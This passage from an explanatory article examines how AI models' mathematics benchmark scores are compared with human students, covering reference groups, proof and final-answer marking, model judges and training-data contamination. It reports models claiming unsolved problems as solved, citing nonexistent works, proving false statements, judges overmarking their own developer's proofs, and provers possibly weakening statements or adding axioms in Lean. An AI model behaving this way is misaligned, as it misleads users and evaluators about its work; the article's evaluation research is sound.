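The average of the six scores is 72%, but Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the two ends of the range, 40% and 90%. The 40% is the score of one PhD student in computer science, and by the formula above it has a margin of about 21 points either way. The 90% is the score of the medallist, whose only mistakes were small arithmetic errors, so it probably reflects the one-hour limit and the lack of a calculator more than any difficulty with the mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an expert with enough time should in theory get everything right.

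The choice of people hardly mattered in 2021, when the best model they tested scored 6.9% and any group of students would have beaten it. It became important as models reached the six students' range of scores. A model with 60% would have beaten one of the students and lost to the other five, so whether it was "at the level of university students" would have depended on which student it was compared with. By 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described MATH as largely saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

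MathArena instead compares models with the top 1% of contestants, who scored 84.4% on the 2025 AIME and 66.8% on the February 2025 HMMT. Of the twelve models Balunovic and colleagues list beside these figures, ten scored higher than the contestants on the AIME and all twelve did on the HMMT. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the AIME and 88.3% on the HMMT.

GPT-5 is 10.6 points above the human line on the AIME. Its score has a margin of error of about 8 points, even if one counts only the 30 different problems and ignores the repeated attempts, so the lead is probably more than luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was level with the human line on both the AIME, where it scored 84.2%, and the HMMT, where it scored 67.5%.

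The top 1% in a contest means the top 1% of the people who entered it. AIME contestants have already done well in earlier rounds, so their top 1% is a much smaller fraction of all school students. HMMT draws a different group of contestants. A model that scores 21.5 points above the top 1% line in one contest and 10.6 points above it in another hasn't necessarily done better in the first, because both the problems and the contestants are different. Neither line describes undergraduates. Two of the other contests in MathArena had no human figures, and the researchers left those entries blank.

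A third kind of reference group is a panel of strong mathematicians recruited for the comparison. The FrontierMath benchmark has problems ranging from advanced undergraduate work to questions that would challenge a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that the benchmark's makers held at MIT in 2025. About 40 people took part in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000, and participants who didn't win a prize received $150 each.

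The average team solved 19% of the problems, or between four and five. OpenAI's o4-mini, then one of the best models on the benchmark, solved 22%, or five problems. Epoch AI considered the two results roughly equal given the size of the test.

Together, the eight teams solved 35% of the problems, counting a problem as solved if any team got it, which put people well ahead of the model. Epoch AI considered this measure too generous to people, since it gave them up to eight tries at each problem while the model had one. The average team score was too harsh, because the problems covered four specialised fields and no team had experts in all of them. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance on the contest problems at around 20–30%.

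Epoch AI then tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark. The contest was harder, with 70% of its problems at research level, compared with 40% of the full set. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, nearly double its actual score of 19% on the full benchmark, so the estimates for people also deserve little trust. Epoch AI said it was unsure whether the adjustment was any good.

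The contest also can't show how models compare with undergraduates. Epoch AI admitted undergraduates with very strong competition records and people with PhDs, and most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts. On the eight problems that needed no more than undergraduate knowledge, o4-mini and the average team both solved about half. Newer models have since overtaken o4-mini, and in 2026 Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra in the lead on mathematics benchmarks. The human scores from 2025 are still usable, but the tie with o4-mini doesn't describe current AI.

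### Advice on choosing the people

Several groups of researchers have published advice on human baselines, the human scores with which models' scores are compared. Much of it is about reporting basic facts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human comparison, developers should explain why.

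Every item in that list also applies outside chemistry and biology. To follow it, a developer reporting DeepSeek's Putnam result would have to say whose score the 90 was and how that student's conditions differed from the model's. Those details would take a sentence or two and would prevent most misunderstandings about such comparisons.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to distinguish the population they want to learn about from the sample they have. It objects to vague labels such as "users" and "workers", and asks researchers to describe people's expertise and experience with AI. "Undergraduates" is just as vague. The guidelines also ask researchers to say when their findings should not be extrapolated. For the Putnam, the population might be mathematics majors while the sample is people who volunteered for a very hard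 contest, and a careful researcher would say how that difference is likely to bias the result.

The same guidelines recommend planning for fairly small effects, between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, and using a strict significance threshold of 0.005. With the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect, this requires roughly 170 to 300 people in each group. These figures are for trials that compare two groups of people, so they don't transfer exactly to a comparison between people and a model, but they suggest that a sample of six students can show very little.

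Researchers agree less on which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The aim is to measure general human ability, including what people learn through education.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world population as the ideal reference but discusses the drawbacks. A sample of everyone would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI could reach "human level" more easily than with a sample of healthy, educated adults. Its solution is to use human data to set a scale for each ability, then place AI systems and different groups of people on that scale. Educated students might score above the world average on one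 scale and below it on another.

In mathematics, comparing a model with adults in general, or with people who have degrees, would be too easy a test to be informative. Most adults would score zero on the Putnam, as would many people with degrees, so a model could beat a representative sample of adults by solving one problem. The sample has to match the claim, so if someone says that a model is better than mathematics undergraduates, it should be compared with mathematics undergraduates, including those who would never enter a competition.

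*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that many tests of "human-like" AI use no human data. It recommends collecting answers from enough people that another team could repeat the result. It also recommends treating people's actual answers as the correct ones, because people often disagree with the official key. That makes sense when testing whether a machine thinks like a person. For Putnam problems, only the advice on sample size applies, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how people respond.

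Recruiting a broad comparison group is difficult in practice. Epoch AI paid its participants, but most still came from Boston's mathematics community. UCL's sample came from a single university, but it consisted of ordinary mathematics students taking an exam that counted, a group that no competition can provide.

### When entrants may have used AI

All these comparisons assume that the work scored as human was done by people rather than AI. This assumption is fair for supervised exams but weaker for contests taken at home.

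Canada had a contest of this kind, the Qualifying Repêchage. The Canadian Mathematical Society (CMS) invited school students who had narrowly missed a place in its national olympiad to try again. They had a week to solve about eight problems at home and submit full written solutions. The 2026 contest was the last.

Bradford (2026), a high-school student in New York, writes in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that the cutoff for advancing reached a perfect score for the first time and that organisers ended the contest because of concerns about cheating. Official figures contradict the claim about the cutoff. The minimum score for an invitation to the olympiad in 2026 was 81%, and the median was 63%.

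The official announcement doesn't support the second part. CMS says it will invite more students directly from the earlier round, which will let it hold the olympiad sooner and avoid a clash with spring break. It doesn't mention AI or cheating. Organisers might have had concerns they didn't publish, but the stated reasons are enough to explain the decision.

From 2025 to 2026, the cutoff rose ten points from 71%, and the median rose eight points from 55%. AI use, easier problems, or a stronger group of students could have caused the increase; 66 students took part in 2026, compared with 83 the year before. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so unsupervised scores are a poor baseline. Bradford reports that performance in supervised contests has hardly changed.

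Cheating would most distort the top scores, which developers most like to quote. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest at home and ten of them submit a model's near-perfect answers. The average score would barely change, but those ten could make up the entire top 1%. A developer who compared a new model with "the top 1% of human contestants" would then be comparing it with another model.

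## How solutions are marked: final answers, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

Scores for a model and a class are comparable only if markers applied the same standard to both. Researchers mark mathematics in three ways, and each can lead them to give credit for bad work or deny it for good work.

| Method | What it checks | What can wrongly get credit | What can wrongly lose credit |
|---|---|---|---|
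| Final-answer grading | Whether the last number or expression matches a key | A right answer from a guess or a faulty argument | Good reasoning with a slip at the end, or an answer the software misreads |
| Proof grading | The whole written argument, with partial credit | A persuasive argument with a hidden gap | An unusual or badly written proof that the marker doesn't follow |
| Formal proof | Every step, by a program | A correct proof of the wrong statement | A good argument that nobody has fully translated |

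### Checking a final answer

Final-answer grading is simple on the AIME and harder when the answer is an expression. If the answer key lists √2/2 and a model writes 1/√2, MathArena's software compares the two algebraically and accepts the answer. It would reject 0.7071, which is only an approximation.

The software also has to find the answer in the model's response. MathArena tells models to put the answer in a box with a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's latest account of its methods, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did this, however detailed the instructions were. MathArena now asks models to restate any answer that its software can't read.

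Balunovic and colleagues also checked by hand any suspiciously short answers, which a company's server might have cut off, and any right answers in a model's working that the software had missed. They did this because the tests are small: with 30 problems and four attempts at each, every misread answer changes the score by 0.8 points. By 2026 the software's marks differed from those of the language model that double-checks it on fewer than 1% of answers.

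Faulty questions are harder to catch. MathArena's researchers built Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, by keeping those that leading models had failed. At a late stage they had 24 problems, and further checking found faults in half of them. Choosing problems that models fail is likely to produce a high share of faulty ones. Suppose 2% of a large pool is faulty, and models fail all of those problems and 5% of the rest. The sound problems they fail make up 4.9% of the pool, so 2/6.9, or 29%, of the failures come from faulty problems.

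Even with perfect software and a perfect key, a right answer can come from an invalid argument. Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

(1/(n + 1)) · Σ C(n, i)ᵏ, summed over i from 0 to n,

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n, i) is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is (2ᵏ + 2)/3. This is a whole number only when k is even, which rules out every odd k. Someone could then try k = 4 with n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, get 1, 6, 41 and 362, and write "all even k".

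That is the correct answer, but four successes don't show that it holds for every n. A pattern can hold for many values before failing. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but equals 41² when n = 40. Under final-answer marking, the guess about even k would get full marks, while a USAMO marker would want a proof that covers every n and every even k.

### High marks for answers, low marks for proofs

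In 2025 this difference in marking greatly affected how good models looked. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of that year's USAMO within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, with instructions to write a full proof and not skip important steps. The researchers later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Four people with experience at or near the level of a national IMO team marked the proofs.

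Seven of the eleven models scored under 5%, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, about 25%, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May reached 30%. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models released before the problems were public. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best of those models scored just under 5%, so the two accounts evidently disagree about Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date.

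The same models did very well when only the final answer counted. Balunovic and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, above the average for the top 1% of contestants.

Part of the drop is due to harder problems, since the USAMO is for students who have already done well on the AIME. The four best models got nearly all their points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. But the mistakes that Petrov and colleagues recorded were mostly of a kind that final-answer grading can't detect. Flawed logic was the most common mistake, and models often called a crucial step trivial without justifying it. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the markers couldn't find.

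The model QwQ made the opposite mistake on problem 5. It correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave only 2 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards models for a boxed answer. QwQ would have received no credit for its deduction if only final answers were marked.

In all but two attempts, the models also claimed to have solved the problem. In those two, o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. Students usually know whether they have solved a problem, so a marker can often learn something from how a student presents an unfinished answer, but there was little to learn from how these models presented theirs.

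A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, and GPT-5.5, which came out the following month, scored 98.2%. If they made MathArena's usual four attempts at each problem, GPT-5.4 lost 8 points out of 168 and GPT-5.5 lost 3. *Proof or Bluff?* was right that the models of early 2025 were severely limited at writing proofs, but its conclusion no longer holds for the best models.

Final answers are still a poor guide to how well a particular model writes proofs, as these figures from *Beyond Benchmarks* show.

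| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4 points apart on final answers but 48 points apart on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on proofs. MathArena's researchers warn that six problems are too few to rank models reliably, so small differences in the last column may well be luck. But the 48-point gap is hard to dismiss because it equals nearly three whole problems.

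Many models also still write proofs of false statements. In another MathArena test, researchers altered true statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to try to prove them. A model could get full credit by pointing out that the statement was false or by saying that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%. The test is harsh because the instruction pushes models towards writing a proof. But a model that can write excellent proofs may also write a confident proof of something false, so a marker has to read every line.

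### How people mark a proof

The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own. Problem 1 is to prove that, for any two fixed positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough. When k = 2, both digits grow as n does. For n = 5, n² is 25, which has the digits 2 and 5 in base 10, and for n = 7, it is 49, which has the digits 3 and 7 in base 14.

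The scheme gives one point for a formula that gives each digit, three for rearranging it into a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound, and one for finishing the argument with a suitable n. The last point requires a proof that nᵏ has at most k digits. A contestant who only noticed the pattern for k = 2 would earn little or nothing.

Two people marked each proof independently, without the model's name on it. This guards against one marker's carelessness and against favouritism towards a particular company. It doesn't help if the marking scheme is too harsh or too generous, because both markers follow it. The anonymity was also incomplete for five of the eleven models, including the four highest scorers. The researchers tested these five after the first round of marking, and the markers had some idea which models they were. This could have affected a few marks, but it could hardly explain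 a gap between 2 points and 8.

Olympiad markers also have conventions about partial credit. The olympiad coach Evan Chen explains on his website that USAMO markers start from 7 and deduct points if a solution is essentially complete, and start from 0 and add points if it is missing a main idea. A solution with a small gap that isn't central gets 5 points, and substantial progress without a solution gets 2. His list of scores has no description for 3 or 4 points.

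Putnam graders are similarly known for giving most solutions either 0 to 2 points or 8 to 10. Bieganowski and colleagues found much the same pattern when they marked models' solutions to their own Putnam-style problems. Only about 6% of those marks fell between 4 and 7.

Putnam markers give little credit for partial progress, which affects how totals compare. Suppose one student gets halfway through all twelve Putnam problems, and another solves three completely and leaves the rest blank. Marking in proportion to progress would give the first student 60 points and the second 30. Under the Putnam convention, the first might get 24 or less, while the second still gets 30. Ranking a model among Putnam students is therefore misleading if its work was marked in proportion to progress, because the students' scores are on a different scale.

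It also means that a lot can depend on one judgement. If two USAMO markers find the same gap, one who thinks it is minor will give 5 points and one who thinks it is central will give 2, a difference of 7% of the marks for the whole paper. At the IMO, people settle such cases by discussion. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, writes that the 2025 briefing for markers described the aim as agreeing on a consistent score together, not as a contest between two sides.

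The best way to compare a model with students is to have the contest's own graders mark both. MathArena arranged this for the 2025 Putnam, whose organisers accepted six sets of AI solutions and marked them with the same rubrics and graders they used for students. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale model scored 86%, or about 103 points, using the check-and-rewrite system that DeepSeek had built to attempt the 2024 Putnam problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* says this score would have placed it among the top three contestants.

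The AI solutions were still handled differently from the students'. Putnam graders mark every student's script in a first round, then mark the best ones again to check that their marking is consistent. The AI solutions entered only the second round. The graders knew that these solutions came from AI, though not from which model, and knowing this could have made them stricter or more lenient. MathArena's researchers also fixed formatting errors in the AI solutions before submitting them, without changing the mathematics.

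The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for advanced students, accepted AI entries without telling the official jury. Entrants submit typed solutions, so AI solutions don't stand out. The UCL researchers also tried to hide the AI's involvement from graders, by copying the model's answers out by hand.

Experts marking for DeepSeek gave it 118 points on the 2024 Putnam, while the official graders awarded the 103 points on the 2025 Putnam. The 15-point drop can't be attributed to the marking alone, because the problems and the underlying model also changed. The 103 is still the better number for a comparison with students.

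### When language models do the marking

Skilled human markers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model, called a model judge, to mark solutions. This worked badly in 2025, when Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof, and asked them to mark the USAMO attempts. The figures below are average totals out of 42.

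| Whose proofs | People's mark | Marked by o3-mini | Marked by Claude 3.7 | Marked by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

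If o3-mini had been the judge, QwQ's nearly worthless proofs would have scored higher than every other model's, and o3-mini's own proofs would have gone from 0.9 points to 19.5. A leaderboard based on these marks would have made the models look mediocre and roughly equal, when most of them could barely do the problems.

The model o4-mini was a better judge, but it overmarked models from OpenAI, its own developer, more than the others. It gave OpenAI's four models an average of 8.5 points too many and the other seven an average of 2.8 too many. The clarity of the OpenAI models' proofs may explain the difference. The human markers found these proofs clearer than most, and a judge that mistakes clarity for correctness would overmark them.

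For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a jury of three model judges and had people check the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several known solutions. The researchers had to rewrite large parts of most schemes because, under some of them, small variations on a valid approach would have lost marks. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format, without changing its mathematics, so that style would affect the marks less. The three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then each marked every rewritten proof and could run code to check calculations.

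The final mark was the lowest of the three judges' marks. If the marks differed by more than two points, as with 7, 4 and 6, each judge saw all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. The researchers had meant to allow a difference of only one point before a second round, but a bug in their program allowed two.

The lowest of the three marks counts because model judges tend to be too generous. If each judge independently missed a fatal gap one time in five, all three would miss it one time in 125. But the judges aren't independent, since models learn from similar data and may miss the same gaps, so the true rate is probably higher.

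People then reviewed every solution, using the judges' explanations. Many models had produced pages of algebra on the two geometry problems, which made up a third of the exam. On these problems, the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every mistake, and mostly checked that similar mistakes had received similar deductions, so a mistake that all three judges missed would have gone undetected.

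The final marks were very close to the jury's. The judges taken one at a time did less well.

| Whose proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

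Gemini gave its own proofs 11.3 points too many and Claude gave its own 11.9 too many, but Gemini was even more generous to Claude's proofs, by 19.1 points. Claude's proofs had more mistakes to overlook, so proportions give a fairer comparison. Gemini failed to deduct 44% of the marks that its own proofs should have lost and 36% of those that Claude's should have lost. For Claude, the figures were about 22% for its own proofs and 23% for Gemini's. These results show at most a slight preference for its own proofs in one of the judges, and considerable general leniency in two of them.

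*Beyond Benchmarks* calls the automated marking highly accurate. GPT-5.4's marks matched the final marks almost exactly, much closer than the 2025 judges' marks were. But the reviewers read the judges' explanations before deciding, which makes agreement more likely than if they had marked from scratch. Gemini also competed, judged, rewrote proofs and wrote the first drafts of the marking schemes. The researchers acknowledge they didn't test how much each safeguard helped.

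Some recent model judges are less accurate. *QEDBENCH* compared model judges with experts on university-level proofs and found that several marked too generously. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, gave up to 0.36 too much on average, on a scale where full marks count as 1. A score from a model judge means little unless readers know which judge was used and how its marking compares with that of people.

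### How well human markers agree

Human markers also disagree with each other, so a model judge shouldn't have to match one person's marks perfectly. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement with 65 answers to first-year exercises from Imperial College London. Three students who had already taken the module wrote the answers, some with deliberate mistakes of the kind a struggling student might make. Each answer received two independent marks from 0 to 5.

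The two marks were identical for only 32.3% of the answers and within one point for 72.3%. Their correlation was 0.49, where 1 means that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. With only 65 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.66. The researchers point to an earlier study by Moore, in which mathematics professors saw most of the same mistakes but took off different numbers of marks, mainly because they disagreed about how serious the mistakes were.

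Imperial's markers had only a general description of each mark, such as "correct solution with minor mistakes". A detailed scheme like the one for USAMO problem 1 should produce better agreement. Most of the answers were also good, and a high correlation is harder to get when the work varies little in quality.

Gohr and colleagues built a system that writes feedback on students' work. To test it, they had a second model turn the feedback into a mark without seeing the student's answer. Marks based on the best version's feedback had a correlation of 0.57 with the final human marks, even when the least successful of five models converted the feedback. They conclude that the best versions agree with human markers about as well as human markers agree with each other, or slightly better.

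The "slightly better" probably comes from how they made the comparison. They compared the system with marks that one of them had settled on after reviewing every disagreement, and such marks should be more reliable than those of a single person. Suppose the settled mark is roughly the average of two equally good markers whose correlation with each other is r. Then

correlation with one marker = correlation with the average × √((1 + r)/2).

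Two human markers correlate at r = 0.49. The system's correlation of 0.57 with the average mark is equivalent to 0.57 × 0.863 ≈ 0.49 with a single marker, the same as between two people. On this evidence, the system is as good as a typical human marker using a vague scheme, which isn't a high standard.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* looked at 28 students' scripts from a discrete mathematics exam. The best model set-ups gave exactly the same mark as the human graders on 22% of answers. This is not directly comparable with the 32.3% for two people at Imperial, because several of the exam's questions were worth more than five points, which makes an exact match less likely. Without a second set of human marks, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from model error.

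Its more useful finding is that the models' marks depended on how strict their instructions were. Told to require explicit evidence and complete justification, the models often marked students too harshly. All six came closer to the human marks when the researchers told them to reward valid ideas despite poor notation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The more generous instructions brought its marks to about the right level but made it worse at telling strong students from weak ones.

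Model judges overmarked other models' proofs in the USAMO tests and undermarked students' answers in this exam. The judges and instructions were different, so the contrast may be a coincidence. Another plausible explanation is that model judges give too much weight to presentation, so they mark a student's answer too low when it has the right idea in clumsy notation and a model's answer too high when it is fluent but wrong. If so, using one model judge to mark both a class and an AI would favour the AI. Testing this would require people and model judges to mark the same mix of student and AI scripts.

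Random disagreement between markers distorts the comparison less than a consistent bias like that. In the Imperial data, the difference between the two marks implies a typical error of about one point out of five for each marker. If Putnam graders were that inconsistent, which is unlikely given their detailed rubrics and second round, the errors on twelve problems would partly cancel and leave a total uncertain by about 7 points out of 120, much less than a lead of 28 points. In an average over 128 students, the random error would nearly vanish, but averaging would not remove the bias of a marker who is consistently too lenient to one side.

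### Proofs that a program checks

Formal proof removes the marker's judgement. In Lean, a person or a model writes both the statement and its proof in a programming language. A very short example is

`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that for any two natural numbers, a + b equals b + a. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a result that Lean already has. Lean accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly that statement. It rejects a proof with a missing step, even if the step is obvious to a mathematician.

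A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly correct, but only for the statement as written in Lean. Someone has to translate the original problem, and they can make mistakes. For example, subtraction in Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The ordinary rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails when a = 3 and b = 5, because the left side is 5. A translator who forgets this can turn a true statement into a false one or make a hard problem trivial.

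When a problem asks for an answer, a careless formal version can also let a prover pass without finding it. For Putnam problem A2, where the answer includes a = 1/π, such a version might let the prover describe a as "the largest number for which the inequality holds", which is true by definition but doesn't give the value 1/π. To prevent this, the formal version has to contain the explicit answer, or a person has to check that the prover gave one.

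A model can also alter the problem it was asked to solve. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes three safeguards for MathArena's Lean test, which uses statements from recent research papers. The software puts the original statement back into the model's file before checking it, in case the model has proved something weaker. It rejects any proof that adds axioms, since a model could otherwise assume what it was meant to prove. A separate tool then checks that the model hasn't redefined familiar notation. Before any of this, two language models compare each statement's Lean translation with the original, and a person reviews it.

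Good mathematics can fail this test because writing it out in full takes so much work. Axiom says the main idea for Putnam problem A5 fits into a couple of paragraphs of English, but AxiomProver's formal proof has 2,054 lines. In the proof of A2, a fact that a person can see from a graph took many lines to establish. The best models scored only 17% in Lean on MathArena's research statements, or 7 of 41 problems. Some of those problems may require thousands of lines, so a low score partly reflects how hard it is to write in Lean.

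Machine checking also gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap gets the same result as a blank page. This would be far harsher than normal marking on a course exam. The difference is smaller on the Putnam, where an incomplete solution usually earns 2 points or fewer out of 10. It is therefore fairly reasonable to count each of AxiomProver's accepted proofs as 10 points, provided the formal statements were faithful to the problems.

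Hardly anyone uses machine-checked proofs to mark students. Gohr and colleagues list several reasons. Students would first have to learn a formal language, and most lecturers don't know one well enough to teach it. Lean requires more detail than professional mathematicians put in their papers. It doesn't check whether a proof is clear, and it gives no credit for a promising idea that doesn't quite work. Its built-in automation also sometimes completes steps that the student couldn't do alone. In some exercises, students are largely supposed to learn how to turn a situation described in words into a precise mathematical statement, and a proof checker can't assess that.

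Some universities have tried Lean as a teaching aid. In one study that Gohr and colleagues describe, first-year students could attend a voluntary workshop, and 99 of them filled in a survey. Some said it helped them understand rigour, while others struggled with the syntax and found the style of proof unnatural. These trials don't produce Lean exam scores for a whole class, so when a company compares its formal proofs with students' results, it is comparing work that a program accepted with work that people marked.

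## Whether the problems were new to the model

Even a proof that Lean accepts is weak evidence of ability if the model learned it from a published solution. Putnam problems and solutions go online soon after each contest, and developers train models on much of the public web, so a model tested on an old exam may have been trained on it.

Balunovic and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it was trained on test problems or variants of them, or if developers used the test to tune the model or choose between versions of it. Training on other problems that use the same techniques can also raise a score, but it isn't normally called contamination. Each of these has a rough equivalent for students.

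| Earlier contact with the test | Equivalent for a student | Cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the exact problem | Knowing the question before the exam | Yes, unless the examiner reused a public question |
| The model trained on a close variant | Having solved a similar problem from a past paper | No |
| The model practised the technique on other problems | Ordinary revision | No |
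| The developer used the test to choose between versions | Ten students sitting the exam under one name and handing in only the best script | Yes |

A student who has worked through past papers has practised the techniques and has probably met close variants of some problems. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) collects all 1,051 problems from the Putnams of 1938 to 2024. At the contest's pace of half an hour per problem, a student could attempt them all in about 525 hours, or ten hours a week for a year. A model can also train on all of them, along with their solutions and the contests of other countries. Bradford has heard people dismiss AI's contest results for this reason, since organisers design the problems around what a keen school student would know, but disagrees with them.

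Training on the exact problems gives a model an advantage that students in the exam didn't have. In the months between the 2024 Putnam and DeepSeek's test, a student could have studied the published solutions and then done very well on the paper at home. That wouldn't be cheating, but nobody would rank the score with those of students who first saw the problems in the exam room. GPT-4 had a similar advantage on some of MIT's questions, because its prompt contained near-copies of them with answers.

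Choosing the version of a model that scores best can raise the reported score even if no version has seen the problems. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems. A single version's score has a standard error of about 9 points, so the best of the ten will score about 64% on average. Real versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller.

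It is hard to distinguish a close variant of a practised problem from a new problem that uses a practised technique. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. In one experiment, they trained an open model, Olmo 3, on half of a set of logic puzzles. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on those puzzles and by 6.5 points on the half left out. Across their experiments, scores on related tests mostly didn't improve. A student who practises only old AIME papers might improve in the same narrow way. However, none of these tests was a mathematics contest, and some of the related tests were poor matches, such as the science questions used for the logic puzzles.

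### Signs of memorised problems

One way to detect memorisation is to show a model only the beginning of a problem and ask it for the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B in this way. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

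| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (part of the MATH benchmark) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school contests) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only this much of each question. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from one problem. It supplied the rest of the original question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

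The Qwen models came out before the 2025 AIME, so one would expect them to complete none of its problems when shown 60% of the text. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the 2025 problems and Llama completed 10%. Some endings must therefore be easy to guess, probably because many AIME problems end with a stock instruction such as "Find m + n". Such guessing can't explain the results with 60% of the text, because both models completed none of the 2025 problems at that length.

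Contamination can also mislead researchers about training methods. Earlier studies had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the training rewarded their answers at random. Wu and colleagues saw this too, but when they switched to freshly generated long arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised solutions. These problems are quite different from contest problems, though, so contamination may not be the only reason for the different results.

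Developers try to remove test problems from training data. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes Anthropic's filters, one of which discards documents that share many 20-token sequences with a test. Rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models still got through. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to reproduce these filters, and their versions caught fewer than 1% of the duplicates the team had found in programming data. No other single method they tried caught more than 6.5%.

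Anthropic noticed the problem when Claude answered a question correctly even though its working was wrong. The question asks for the probability that a randomly chosen set of divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has 2025 as its least common multiple, then for the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms. 2025 has 15 divisors, which form 32,768 possible sets. Of these, 27,904 qualify, so the probability is 109/128 and the answer is 237.

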